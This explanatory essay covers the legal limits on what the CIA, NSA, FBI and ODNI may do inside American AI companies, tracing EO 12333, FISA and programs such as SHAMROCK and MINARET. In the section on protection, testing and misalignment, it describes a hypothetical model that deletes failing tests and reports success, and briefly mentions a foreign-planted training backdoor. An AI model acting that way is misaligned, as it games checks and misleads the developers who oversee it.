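# Legal limits on what US intelligence agencies may do inside American AI companies

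## The agencies, the kinds of law and the question

The United States has no separate domestic intelligence service like Britain's MI5. Under federal law, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) pursue foreign targets, while the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which is also a police force, does most domestic intelligence work. This division dates from the National Security Act of 1947.

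The companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, fit the division badly. They are American, with most of their staff and computers inside the country, but foreign governments have strong reasons to steal from them. Intelligence agencies also know more than almost anyone else about some of the things their models can do, such as breaking into computer networks. In June 2026 a presidential order made the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models have advanced hacking capabilities. An intelligence agency might go further and help oversee models that act against their developers' intentions. Whether the law forbids this depends on the agency, what it would do at the company, and whether the company has agreed.

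### Four agencies

The FBI is part of the Department of Justice and answers to the Attorney General. Its agents have full police powers, including carrying guns, making arrests and searching premises under warrants. It also does counterintelligence, which means gathering information and acting to protect against spying, sabotage or assassination carried out for foreign powers, organizations or persons, or for international terrorists. Under *Executive Order 12333* (1981), the main presidential order on intelligence work, the FBI's director coordinates counterintelligence inside the United States and the CIA's director coordinates it outside. The order does not cover ordinary law enforcement. For example, it would apply to an FBI visit to a lab about an engineer who may be working for a foreign intelligence service, but not to a visit about an accountant's embezzlement.

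The CIA belongs to no department. It collects foreign intelligence, meaning information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organizations or persons, or international terrorists, and it relies heavily on human sources. Congress explicitly denied it police powers. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of the Central Intelligence Agency*, the agency's head has "no police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions". Internal security functions are policing and security work inside the United States. The Rockefeller Commission, which President Ford set up in 1975 to examine the CIA's activities at home, reprinted almost the same ban from the 1947 act that created the agency.

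The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War. The agency's older job is signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals for foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Its other job is defensive, and its director oversees the protection of national security systems, the government computer systems used for intelligence, military command or classified work. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, Horizon's June 2026 guide to the government's AI work, notes that the same officer commands US Cyber Command, the military's organization for operations in computer networks. The NSA has guards who police its own premises, but it has no general power to arrest anyone or to search an American office.

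The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also stands outside the departments and has no police powers. Congress created it after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to coordinate what are now 18 intelligence agencies (Banco, *US intelligence employees brace for cuts under new director*, 2026). Its director heads these agencies, collectively called the Intelligence Community, and oversees the national intelligence budget. The office itself may collect information only openly or from public sources. It is hard to judge how much coordinating it can do at present. In July 2026 the acting director, Bill Pulte, announced a 30% staff cut hours before the Senate voted on a permanent successor (DiMolfetta, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*, 2026). By November the new director, Jay Clayton, was asking some of the dismissed employees to come back,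 according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

### Which rule prevails

An agency needs legal authority for whatever it does. The Rockefeller Commission's *Legal Analysis* made this point about the CIA, which has only the authority that the Constitution or statutes give it, and whose functions must all relate in some way to foreign intelligence. An agency may therefore lack the power to do something that no rule forbids. This matters for misbehaving AI models, a problem Congress did not have in mind when it created the CIA in 1947.

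The Constitution ranks above statutes, and statutes rank above executive orders. Executive Order 12333 expressly provides that nothing in it authorizes an agency to violate the Constitution or a statute. Presidents have sometimes argued that a particular statute intrudes on powers the Constitution gives to them alone, but that is an argument about what the Constitution means and doesn't change the ranking. The Attorney General procedures, which are each agency's rules for collecting, keeping and sharing information about Americans, rank below the order, and the agency's internal manuals rank below the procedures.

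Rules that rank below statutes, such as executive orders and agency procedures, govern much of the agencies' daily work. When it published material from a federal privacy watchdog's review, the CIA (2022) acknowledged that many of its core activities fall outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 statute on spying inside the United States. Those activities are instead governed by the executive order and the procedures that the CIA's director and the Attorney General issued under it.

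A document's title is a poor guide to its rank. The Defense Department's Manual 5240.01, in force since August 2016, contains the Attorney General procedures for the department's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and the department cannot rewrite those procedures alone. The NSA's *Annex A to Policy 12-3* (2022) is an ordinary internal document that reprints the manual for NSA staff, with general references to defense intelligence agencies changed to refer to the NSA.

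| Layer | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | The Fourth Amendment, on searches and seizures | Congress and the states together, by amendment; the courts can change how it applies |
| Statute | National Security Act; FISA | Congress, with the president's signature or by a two-thirds vote of both houses over a veto |
| Executive order | Executive Order 12333 | The president alone |
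| Attorney General procedures | Defense Manual 5240.01 | The head of the agency or its department, with the Attorney General's approval and after consulting the Director of National Intelligence |
| Internal manual | The NSA's annex | The agency, within the limits of everything above |

Two limits on the CIA illustrate the ranking. The ban on police powers is in a statute, so only Congress can lift it. Executive Order 12333 bars the CIA from electronic surveillance inside the United States, except for training, testing and countermeasures against hostile surveillance. A president could remove that rule without Congress, although FISA would still apply to whatever the CIA then did. Procedures are somewhat harder to change quietly than the table suggests, because the executive branch must make new ones available to the House and Senate intelligence committees.

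### Why a lab counts as a US person

Most of these rules protect what the law calls US persons. FISA's definition, in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, covers citizens, permanent residents, associations with a substantial number of members from those two groups, and corporations incorporated in the United States. Executive Order 12333 has a very similar list. Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated in Delaware, so each company is itself a US person. Intelligence agencies may collect, keep or share information about such a company only under their own procedures approved by the Attorney General.

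Foreign ownership can change this only in extreme cases. The order excludes a corporation that a foreign government directs and controls. FISA excludes one only if the foreign government openly acknowledges that control, so a Delaware company secretly controlled by a foreign state would lose its status under the order but keep it under FISA. A minority stake held by a foreign sovereign wealth fund would not by itself meet either test. Place of incorporation matters more for ordinary businesses. Under the wording of both definitions, a subsidiary incorporated in London is not a US person, even if its parent is in California.

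The company's status does not extend to its staff. An engineer with a green card, as a permanent resident, is a US person, but a colleague on a temporary work visa is not. The difference matters when the government wants to treat one of them under FISA as an "agent of a foreign power", the category of individual it may target for surveillance. For the engineer, the usual ground in a spying case is that the person *knowingly* gathers intelligence in secret for a foreign power, in a way that breaks or may break American criminal law. For the colleague, a looser ground is also available, which is that the person acts on behalf of a foreign power that spies in the United States against American interests, in circumstances that indicate the person may take part in the spying. The government must still show a tie to a foreign power, and holding a foreign passport does not count as one.

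Foreign users of a lab's products have even less protection. An Indonesian customer in Jakarta is neither a US person nor in the United States. Section 702 of FISA, which uses the act's general definition of a US person, lets agencies obtain such people's communications from American providers without individual warrants. Two files on the same server in a lab's data center can therefore have quite different protection, depending on whether they concern the company, an employee or a customer abroad.

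### Protection, testing and misalignment

The government's "AI security" work at a lab could include at least three separate jobs for an agency, and the law treats each differently. Officials and journalists often speak of this work as one activity.

An agency could protect the lab from foreign spies. This is the most familiar job, and agencies already have instructions to do it. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, directs the NSA's AI Security Center to work with willing companies to secure their technology, including against distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a company's model. According to Horizon, this might involve joint exercises in attacking a company's defenses, help with vetting staff, shared security research and the hardening of data centers. The FBI investigates spies and computer intrusions.

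An agency could also test what a lab's models can do, such as whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in banking software. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is a Commerce Department office and not an intelligence agency, runs such tests by agreement with developers, and the NSA's role in them has grown.

Or an agency could check whether a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims or uses means that its developer did not intend. Suppose a company tells a model to repair a program that keeps failing its tests, and the model deletes the tests, then reports that the program now passes. The model did something its developer did not want and gave a misleading account of it, although this involved no theft, break-in or unusual skill.

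Testing for capabilities and checking for misalignment are easy to confuse, because both involve running a model and watching the result. In a capability test, the examiner tells the model to break into a practice network and records whether it succeeds. In a check for misalignment, the examiner gives the model an ordinary task and looks for break-ins that nobody requested. A capability test can often be run through the same kind of connection a customer uses, but an examiner looking for misalignment may also want the company's records of how the model behaved during training and in the company's daily work. Those records can include employees' messages and users' conversations, so the examiner is much more likely to see information about US persons.

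Horizon's survey covers the tasks of more than a dozen departments, agencies and White House offices, and none of them has a stated duty to check American companies' models for misalignment. The closest task is research on the "robustness and control" of AI systems, which Horizon thinks DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, might contribute to, but such research is quite different from overseeing a particular company's model.

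The facts of a case can still change which job it falls under. If a foreign service had secretly tampered with a model's training so that it misbehaved on command, the misbehavior would be evidence of sabotage, and investigating it would be counterintelligence. The harder case is the model that deletes the tests without any foreign involvement.

### Consent, compulsion and secrecy

A company's consent affects what the law allows more than almost any other factor. Executive Order 12333 requires each agency's procedures to permit the collection of information with the consent of the person concerned, and a lab counts as a person for this purpose. Under the order, acquiring a private electronic communication is not "electronic surveillance" if one party to it has consented, and FISA has a similar rule for wire and cable communications intercepted inside the country. The order also bars agencies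 other than the FBI from conducting "unconsented" physical searches inside the United States, with a few narrow exceptions. An NSA specialist who inspects a lab's servers at the lab's invitation is therefore in a very different legal position from one who gets into them without permission, even if both look at the same files.

Consent has limits, though. A lab can agree to share its own information, but it is less clear that it can agree on behalf of employees or customers whose messages it stores. A lab also cannot give an agency a function that the law denies it. The CIA could not police a lab's staff even at the lab's invitation, because the statute bars the agency from internal security functions.

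An agency that lacks a company's consent must use compulsion or secrecy. If the agency uses compulsion, the company knows of the demand but has no right simply to refuse, as when FBI agents arrive with a search warrant. If the agency collects information secretly, the company may never learn of it. FISA governs much of what agencies may do by either method inside the United States. The executive order also bars anyone from joining an American organization on behalf of an intelligence agency without disclosing the connection to the organization's officials, except under procedures that the Attorney General has approved.

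Some arrangements are hard to classify. Agencies may sign contracts with private companies without revealing that they are the sponsor, so a company can agree to work without knowing whom it is for. A company may also know who is asking but feel unable to refuse. In June 2026, within weeks of the orders that set up voluntary cooperation, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. A developer that then lets government testers in mainly because it fears the same treatment has still consented in the sense that intelligence law uses.

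## How foreign and domestic intelligence were separated, 1947 to 1978

In 1947 Congress wanted one agency to tell the president what foreign countries could do and intended to do, but several members worried about what else it might do. Clarence Brown, a Republican representative from Ohio, said he did not want any president to have a private "gestapo". The National Security Act therefore gave the new CIA no police powers or internal security functions. Congress took the ban almost word for word from the directive that set up the CIA's predecessor, the Central Intelligence Group, a year earlier.

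The Rockefeller Commission's *The Sources of CIA Authority* traces the ban to members' fear of a secret police and their wish to keep the CIA out of the FBI's territory. General Hoyt Vandenberg, who ran the Central Intelligence Group, supported the ban. Brown asked whether the agency's head could go into his income tax records. Navy Secretary James Forrestal doubted it, and thought a director who tried would have "a very short life". The scientist Vannevar Bush said the country already had the FBI for internal matters, and that very few citizens believed this arrangement would get out of control. The House also wrote the CIA's functions into the statute, so that no president could change them without going back to Congress. The ban is now in section 3036(d) of Title 50, and its wording in a 2026 release of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* is almost unchanged.

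The CIA could still collect foreign intelligence from American companies. Allen Dulles, who later ran the agency, told a closed House hearing that businesses and charities learned a lot by sending people abroad, and that there ought to be a way to collect that information at home. Representative Manasco of Alabama replied that the committee did not want the agency collecting information on Americans, but he was happy for it to go to Chicago and talk to the presidents of machinery firms with offices overseas. In 1948 the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior security officials, assigned the CIA to openly collect foreign intelligence inside the United States. By 1975 the council had not assigned it to collect secretly there, and the commission thought the CIA's authority to do so was unclear. A CIA officer who asks an AI lab's executives what their staff have noticed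 about a rival in Shenzhen is doing much the same thing Dulles described.

Whether the ban covers an activity depends mainly on its purpose. The Rockefeller Commission concluded that an activity is prohibited if its principal purpose is to prosecute crimes or to protect against civil disorder or domestic insurrection. It is allowed, within limits, if its principal purpose is foreign intelligence or the agency's own security. The CIA may therefore pass on evidence of a crime that it comes across in its foreign work. It may also share technical expertise with law enforcement agencies, provided it takes no active part in their operations. On that reading, CIA engineers could show FBI agents how to recognize a chip from an AI lab's data center that had been tampered with, but they could not help arrest the employee who installed it.

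The NSA began without a ban like the CIA's. Truman created it in 1952 by a top-secret directive, and its operations rested entirely on executive directives. The Church Committee, a Senate panel led by Frank Church of Idaho, investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. According to its 1976 report, *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, the NSA's general counsel held that no statute controlled the agency's signals intelligence. He also held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, did not apply when the agency intercepted Americans' international messages for foreign intelligence. The agency did accept that it had no law enforcement function. The committee suggested that Congress consider giving the NSA the same ban as the CIA, but Congress has never enacted one.

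### Four programs aimed at or reaching Americans

The CIA's Operation CHAOS looked for foreign connections behind American protest movements, a purpose that on its face was foreign intelligence. The Rockefeller Commission found that over six years the operation's staff compiled some 13,000 files, including files on 7,200 American citizens. They also entered the names of more than 300,000 people and organizations in a computer index and sent 3,000 memoranda to the FBI. The operation eventually had a staff of 52, and even the counterintelligence staff it was part of had little chance to review its work. A test based on purpose gives weak protection here, because an agency looking for foreign influence can investigate almost anyone before concluding that there is none.

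The NSA was running a similar search through intercepted messages, using watch lists of names and phrases that it had kept since the early 1960s. In October 1967 the Army's intelligence chief asked it for any sign that foreign governments were influencing peace groups and "Black Power" organizations. A senior NSA official later called the request unprecedented. In 1969 the NSA formalized the program under the codename MINARET and told its staff to keep the agency's name off the reports. By 1973 about 1,200 American names had appeared on the list, about 950 of them supplied by the FBI. The NSA sent out about 2,000 reports between 1969 and 1973, and it estimated that a tenth came from messages between two Americans. The Church Committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for, or control of, the dissidents.

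In 1973 a Justice Department official learned of MINARET while checking whether any agency had eavesdropped on the defendants in a criminal case. He and Attorney General Elliot Richardson concluded that the watch lists were of "questionable legality". The NSA then dropped the American names, which ended the program.

Another NSA operation of those years came much closer to police work. The Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs, a forerunner of the Drug Enforcement Administration, wanted to listen to drug deals arranged from telephone booths in New York, but decided that it could not legally tap the booths. In 1970 the NSA began monitoring the international links that carried the calls, which gave it access to calls between South America and cities all over the United States. The CIA joined in late 1972 and withdrew in February 1973, after deciding that the work was law enforcement. The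 Church Committee agreed and said the CIA had violated its charter by taking part. The NSA ended the operation in June 1973 for similar reasons, but kept monitoring some of the same links for foreign intelligence until July 1975.

Between 1956 and 1971, the FBI's COINTELPRO tried to disrupt organizations as different as the Communist Party and the Ku Klux Klan, often by turning their members against one another. The program crossed no boundary between agencies, since domestic security was already the FBI's job. Its name is short for "counterintelligence program", which the Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) calls a misnomer for covert action against Americans. The committee sorted the targets into five groups and described the program as "a sophisticated vigilante operation". Bush's reassurance of 1947 had proved inadequate, because keeping the CIA out of domestic work did nothing to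 restrain the FBI.

### What the telegraph companies agreed to

The NSA's SHAMROCK is the closest of these programs to an AI lab's situation because it depended on companies agreeing to help. During the Second World War, military censors had seen all international telegrams. In August 1945, two Army representatives went to New York to keep some of that access in peacetime. An official at ITT refused outright. Western Union agreed to take part unless the Attorney General ruled the plan illegal. The representatives then returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company that failed to cooperate. ITT's president agreed on condition that the Attorney General approved, and RCA's president was willing to take part on similar terms.

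The companies' lawyers all advised against allowing the copying. The Communications Act of 1934 forbade anyone who handled a message to divulge its contents. The executives also feared that the communications workers' union would find out. The companies were apparently ready to ignore the legal advice if the Attorney General would protect them. The Church Committee found no document in which he promised to do so, but the copying began within weeks. Forrestal, by then Secretary of Defense, reassured ITT and RCA in 1947 but warned them that he could not bind his successors. In 1948 he tried and failed to get Congress to change the 1934 act. His successor repeated the assurances in 1949, and the companies seem not to have asked for any after that.

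At first, government staff sorted the telegrams by hand, and there were so many that selecting them by content was hardly practical. RCA then began storing its traffic on magnetic tape. By 1964 the NSA could check the tapes electronically against its selection lists and find telegrams sent by Americans on the watch lists. In the last two or three years of the program, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

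The companies knew very little of this. At a November hearing, the Church Committee (1975) reported testimony that they had understood from the start that the government would take only the messages of foreign intelligence targets. None could find a record of any agreement. No official could remember anyone asking whether the NSA was reading American customers' telegrams, and the NSA never volunteered the information. In Washington, staff at two of the companies thought the copies were going to the FBI. In 1968 a vice president of Western Union International came across the NSA's microfilm machine in the company's transmission room, and the company had to find out whose it was. The companies said they had acted out of patriotism and received nothing in return.

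Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK in May 1975. The telegraph companies' consent had given the government access to the telegrams, but it did not protect the people who sent them. The Church Committee thought that taking the telegrams without a warrant appeared to violate the senders' Fourth Amendment rights, and that picking out messages for the watch lists would have broken the 1934 act. If an AI lab gave an agency access to its users' stored conversations, those users would be in much the same position as the telegraph companies' customers. SHAMROCK also suggests that a lab should put in writing what an agency may take and what it may do with it. The telegraph companies agreed to one use of their traffic, and better sorting equipment later made a quite different use possible without any new request.

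### The Keith decision and the gap it left

While these programs were still running, the Supreme Court ruled on wiretaps inside the country in *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), usually called the Keith decision after the trial judge. The government had charged three people with conspiring to destroy government property, and one of them with dynamiting a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Federal agents had overheard that defendant on wiretaps that the Attorney General had approved without a warrant. The Attorney General said the wiretaps were meant to gather intelligence on "domestic organizations" that might attack the government.

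The government argued that Congress had exempted national security from the 1968 wiretap law. It also argued that gathering intelligence was different from collecting evidence for a trial, that judges lacked the knowledge to assess subtle security threats, and that informing judges would risk leaks. The justices ruled against the government without a dissent. They read the 1968 law as neutral, leaving the president's powers as they were. They thought that if the Attorney General could not explain a threat to a judge, there was reason to doubt that he had probable cause. The danger of leaks did not persuade them, because judges already handled warrants in spying cases. Their underlying worry was that "domestic security" is a vague idea, and that officials who act on it alone will be tempted to watch their critics.

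The decision requires the government to get a judge's approval before conducting this kind of domestic electronic surveillance. The U.S. Supreme Court defined a domestic organization as a group made up of American citizens with no significant connection to a foreign power. A typical American lab fits that description reasonably well. The government would need a warrant to tap the lab's telephones to learn why a model had been deleting tests, if no foreign power were involved.

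The justices expressly gave no opinion on surveillance of foreign powers and their agents, and they admitted that some cases would be hard to classify as foreign or domestic. The rule for foreign intelligence wiretaps remained unsettled for the next six years. In 1974 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the 1934 act did not make surveillance unlawful if its only purpose was foreign intelligence. The appeals court in Washington decided a harder case, *Zweibon v. Mitchell*, in 1975. The government had tapped the Jewish Defense League, an American group, because it said the group's activities were harming relations with the Soviet Union. The trial judge had accepted this as a foreign matter that needed no warrant. The appeals court disagreed because the league was neither an agent of a foreign power nor working with one.

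In Keith, the Supreme Court also suggested that Congress might set looser rules for domestic security warrants than for ordinary criminal ones, and might let a specially designated court issue them. When Congress passed FISA in 1978, it applied the idea of a special court to cases involving foreign powers and their agents inside the United States, which Keith had left open. It did not write separate rules for purely domestic threats.

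### Soldiers, police and technical help

The NSA has no ban like the CIA's, so the main statute that keeps it away from police work is the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878. The act makes it a crime to use the armed forces to execute the law, unless the Constitution or a statute authorizes it. For decades it named only the Army and the Air Force, and in 2021 Congress added the Navy, the Marine Corps and the Space Force.

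The NSA belongs to the Defense Department but is not on that list, and its staff includes both civilians and military personnel, so how far the act directly applies to it is open to some argument. The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* notes past cases that applied the act to civilian employees of the armed forces. An abridged version from 2018 adds that the department's own regulations go further than the act, keeping all the services, including civilian personnel, out of direct involvement in law enforcement. Only a handful of prosecutions are known since 1878, and the military mostly obeys the act out of self-restraint.

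The act and the regulations restrict taking part in enforcement, such as searching an office or making an arrest. Related provisions in Title 10 of the U.S. Code let the Defense Department share information with civilian police, lend them equipment and train them to use it. An NSA engineer should not search a suspect's desk at a lab for the FBI, but could explain to FBI agents how an intruder got into the lab's network. The Rockefeller Commission drew a similar line for the CIA.

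Much of what the NSA might do at a lab, such as helping a willing company secure its servers or testing a model by agreement, is not law enforcement. NSA staff would be enforcing the law if Congress made such tests compulsory and they had to force their way into companies that refused. Even then, Congress could authorize the forced entry in the same statute, since the act makes an exception for whatever a statute expressly allows.

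### The orders of 1976 and 1978

The Rockefeller Commission had recommended that the president issue an order barring the CIA from collecting information about the domestic activities of US citizens, with exceptions for people suspected of spying and a few others. *Executive Order 11905* (Ford, 1976), signed in February 1976, about two months before the Church Committee published its final report, went well beyond this. It applied to the foreign intelligence agencies generally, and it protected companies incorporated in the United States as well as citizens and permanent residents. It also barred the CIA from electronic surveillance inside the country, apart from testing equipment. Foreign intelligence agencies could not take part in domestic law enforcement unless the law expressly allowed it, but they could still give other federal agencies specialized equipment or technical knowledge.

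*Executive Order 12036* (Carter, 1978) replaced Ford's order in January 1978, nine months before FISA became law. It tightened the rules for intrusive methods. Where the police would need a warrant, an intelligence agency now needed one to act against a US person, unless the president had authorized that type of activity and the Attorney General had approved the particular case. To approve it, the Attorney General had to find probable cause to believe that the person was an agent of a foreign power. This partly filled the gap that the Keith decision had left. Carter amended the order in 1979, after FISA had passed, and President Reagan revoked it in December 1981 with Executive Order 12333.

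## Executive Order 12333, 1981 to 2026

George W. Bush amended Reagan's order in 2003, 2004 and 2008, and the 2008 version is current. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2008) explained that the order had to reflect the new structure of the Intelligence Community, which Congress had reorganized in 2004 under a single director.

The 2008 revision also moved several sections, and older writing about the order uses the old numbers. In the 1981 text, the CIA's duties were in section 1.8 and the FBI's in 1.14. They are now in 1.7(a) and 1.7(g), and the definitions have moved from 3.4 to 3.5. Section 1.13 is named for the FBI but covers only technical help to foreign intelligence and police services. Part 2, which contains most of the rules on Americans, kept its numbering.

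### What each agency may work on

Part 1 assigns duties to the intelligence agencies. Under section 1.7(a), the CIA collects foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, openly or secretly. It may also carry out counterintelligence operations that don't violate the 1947 ban on internal security functions.

The NSA's list in 1.7(c) is narrower and mainly covers signals intelligence and the protection of national security systems. No other agency may engage in signals intelligence unless the Secretary of Defense delegates the work to it. The list does not include recruiting human sources or protecting private companies' computers. The NSA therefore needs another authority to secure a lab's data center, unless the work also protects the government's own systems.

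Under 1.7(g), the FBI collects foreign intelligence and counterintelligence under the Attorney General's supervision. If the CIA wants to use a secret human source in San Francisco, the FBI's director coordinates that work under 1.3(b)(20). If an agency goes ahead without coordinating, 1.5(h) requires the head of the agency or its department to inform the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence.

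Section 1.4(i) lets the president add to these lists by directing the agencies to perform other functions related to intelligence activities.

### Ten kinds of information about Americans

Section 2.3 lists ten kinds of information about US persons that each agency's Attorney General procedures must permit it to collect, keep and share. Several could easily come up at a lab:

- public information, and information that the person concerned has agreed to provide (2.3(a));
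- foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, including about companies (2.3(b));
- information needed to protect the safety of any person or organization (2.3(d));
- information about people who might become sources, to judge whether they are suitable (2.3(f));
- signs of a crime that an agency comes across by accident (2.3(i)).

The remaining kinds cover lawful investigations, the protection of intelligence sources and methods, security inquiries, overhead reconnaissance and administration.

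Fitting one of these descriptions does not by itself permit collection. The CIA's *Central Intelligence Agency Intelligence Activities* (2017), which contains the agency's Attorney General procedures, permits collection only in the course of an authorized activity and for a purpose that matches the agency's duties. A CIA analyst may read a lab's published safety report to learn what a foreign government could do with the model, but may not use the same report to start a general file on the lab's executives. The procedures also forbid collecting information on US persons solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, such as a researcher's essays criticizing the government. Operation CHAOS would have been hard to justify under this rule, although the word "solely" could allow such collection if the collector can name a second purpose.

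The safety category in section 2.3(d) is unusually broad because it isn't limited to foreign threats. It permits an agency to hold a certain kind of information but does not make the agency responsible for preventing every danger. The category could help an agency that wants to study a misaligned model only if that agency already has a relevant mission.

### The limit on learning about domestic activities

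The most important limit for a lab is in section 2.3(b). If an agency can get foreign intelligence only by collecting it inside the United States, the FBI should normally collect it. Other agencies may do so only when the intelligence is "significant", and never "for the purpose of acquiring information concerning the domestic activities of United States persons".

Suppose the CIA wants to know whether a Chinese company has been distilling an American lab's model, and the lab's security team has the evidence. The CIA may ask for it because the purpose is to learn what a foreign organization is doing, even though the answer will probably reveal a good deal about the lab's own defenses. If a CIA officer instead asks when the lab will finish training its next model, the CIA may not collect the answer as foreign intelligence, however useful, because it concerns the domestic activities of a US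 person.

The limit on collecting foreign intelligence does not apply when a lab volunteers its training schedule, because the lab is providing information by consent under 2.3(a), which does not contain the limit. But the CIA would still need a purpose within its own duties, and an American company's schedule is not, by itself, foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The NSA might have a better reason to receive the schedule, for example if the government planned to run the new model on a classified network that the NSA's director has to protect.

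The limit also doesn't mention counterintelligence. If an engineer in California copies model weights for a foreign intelligence service, that is a domestic activity in the ordinary sense, but agencies may collect information about it as counterintelligence.

The order defines neither "significant" nor "domestic activities", and the second term is especially hard to apply to AI labs. Many labs sell to customers all over the world, and a decision made in San Francisco to release a model affects what foreign armies and criminals can do the next day. An officer could also argue that judging what a foreign spy would gain from a lab requires knowing nearly everything the lab has built. The text does not rule this argument out, but if it were generally accepted, the limit would mean very little for any company that foreign spies want to steal from.

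### Open conversations under the agencies' procedures

Defense Department Manual 5240.01 treats the limit as a preference for open methods. Inside the United States, a defense agency such as the NSA may collect foreign intelligence about US persons from public sources, or from someone who knows the information is going to the Defense Department. To use less open methods, the agency must be looking for significant foreign intelligence, must not be trying to learn about Americans' domestic activities, and must coordinate with the FBI.

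The CIA's procedures divide collection methods into three groups. Basic collection covers public information and information that US persons agree to provide about themselves, and it needs no supervisor's approval. Standard collection mostly draws on what other people already know or have on file, and it usually needs approval from a station chief, a senior operations official or a supervisor they designate. Special collection covers methods that the police would need a warrant to use.

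An open interview can involve more than one of these groups. For example, a lab researcher who has just returned from a conference in Beijing might willingly talk to a CIA officer. Questions about the researcher's own contacts there are basic collection. Questions about an American colleague who also attended are standard collection, because the colleague has not agreed to it. Questions about the Chinese engineers at the conference are not directed at a US person, so these approval rules do not apply, although the CIA's internal regulations might. Such interviews are the present form of the open contact with businesses that Allen Dulles described to Congress in 1947.

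The CIA counts information as public if anyone can get it by subscription or purchase on generally available terms. An officer could therefore use an ordinary paid account with a lab's chatbot to see what the released model can do. The definition excludes an unreleased model that the lab shows only to government testers, and any commercial data set that a seller has tailored so closely to government use that a private buyer could not get the same thing.

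The procedures also require the CIA to presume that anyone known to be inside the United States is a US person until it has specific information to the contrary. An engineer on a temporary visa therefore starts with the same protection as a citizen, but loses it once the CIA learns about the visa.

The rule on consent is less protective. Under the CIA's definition, an agency can infer consent where someone has published "adequate notice". If a lab's privacy policy warned users that the company may pass their conversations to intelligence agencies, the CIA could argue that everyone who kept using the product had consented. The procedures don't specify how prominent or detailed the notice must be, and a sentence near the end of a long policy seems a weak basis for inferring consent.

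If a lab handed over a month of user conversations, the CIA would probably be unable to review them all promptly. In that case, it would have to document the purpose of the collection, how it obtained the data and what it did to limit the amount. Stricter handling rules would apply to conversations likely to identify many Americans or reveal sensitive things about them. Only trained staff could see them, and the agency would have to record their searches. A search for a particular American would need a written explanation where practicable, unless that person had consented. The agency would have to destroy unreviewed conversations within five years of making them available to its analysts, though its director could extend this on national security grounds. The agency could keep less sensitive material for 25 years.

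### Surveillance and searches

Section 2.4 requires agencies to use "the least intrusive collection techniques feasible" inside the United States and against US persons abroad. Under the CIA's version of this rule, staff may use a more intrusive method only if a less intrusive one cannot provide intelligence of the nature, reliability and timeliness they need. An agency therefore has no good reason to obtain a lab's access logs secretly if the lab would readily share them, though it might have one if the suspected spy was in charge of the logs.

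Before an agency uses any method that would require a warrant in a police investigation, section 2.5 also requires the Attorney General to find probable cause, in each case, that the method is directed against a foreign power or its agent. Curiosity about a lab's research or concern about how its model behaves is not enough. The agency must still comply with FISA where it applies.

The order is stricter for the CIA, which under section 2.4(a) cannot intercept a lab's internal messages inside the United States even with the Attorney General's approval. The agency can ask the FBI to do it instead. If the FBI has no interest of its own in the matter, the CIA's director sends it a formal written request that must explain why the FBI should do the work. Section 2.12 forbids agencies to ask anyone to do what the order prohibits, but it doesn't bar this request, because the order doesn't prohibit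 the FBI from conducting electronic surveillance. The FBI must still meet every legal requirement that would apply to a case of its own.

Selling to an intelligence agency can expose a lab's staff to physical surveillance by that agency. Section 2.4(c) generally reserves physical surveillance of Americans inside the country to the FBI, but it lets an agency conduct such surveillance on its own present and former contractors and their employees. The CIA's procedures repeat this exception. A lab that sells the CIA a model becomes a contractor, so as the rule is worded, CIA officers could follow one of its engineers in Seattle. They would still need a purpose within the agency's duties, such as protecting classified information to which the engineer had access. The exception does not cover staff at a lab with no government contracts.

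The location of a lab's computers also matters, because the CIA treats a computer search as taking place where the machine is, regardless of where the officer is. The agency may not search a lab's server in Virginia without consent. It could search the same company's server in Frankfurt if the CIA's general counsel, its director and the Attorney General all approved, along with FISA's special court where the law requires it. They would need probable cause that the target was an agent, officer or employee of a foreign power, and the information would have to be significant foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A typical lab would not meet that test. These approvals would not protect a German subsidiary that ran the server, because it would not be a US person.

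Agencies can also collect a lab's data abroad without targeting the lab. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026) describes bulk collection under the order, in which agencies take entire data sets, such as all the data passing through a foreign data center, without first choosing a person or account. No court supervises this collection. It could include an American user's conversation with a chatbot if the company routed the conversation through a country where agencies were collecting data in bulk.

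### Technical help and contracts

Section 2.6 covers assistance to law enforcement and other civil authorities. Under 2.6(c), an intelligence agency may provide equipment, technical knowledge or expert staff to any federal department or agency. The general counsel of the lending agency or department must approve each loan of experts. This is probably the simplest way for intelligence specialists to help another department test a model. CAISI, as part of the Commerce Department, could ask the NSA for specialists in evaluating a model's hacking ability, and the NSA wouldn't need to claim that the model was a foreign intelligence target. The specialists would be helping with Commerce's work, so the lab's agreement with Commerce would matter more than the NSA's ordinary intelligence functions.

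The CIA can also lend experts, but a statute bars it from exercising police powers. That ban also limits the CIA's use of section 2.6(b), which lets intelligence agencies take part in law enforcement work against foreign spies, international terrorists and drug traffickers unless another law prevents it.

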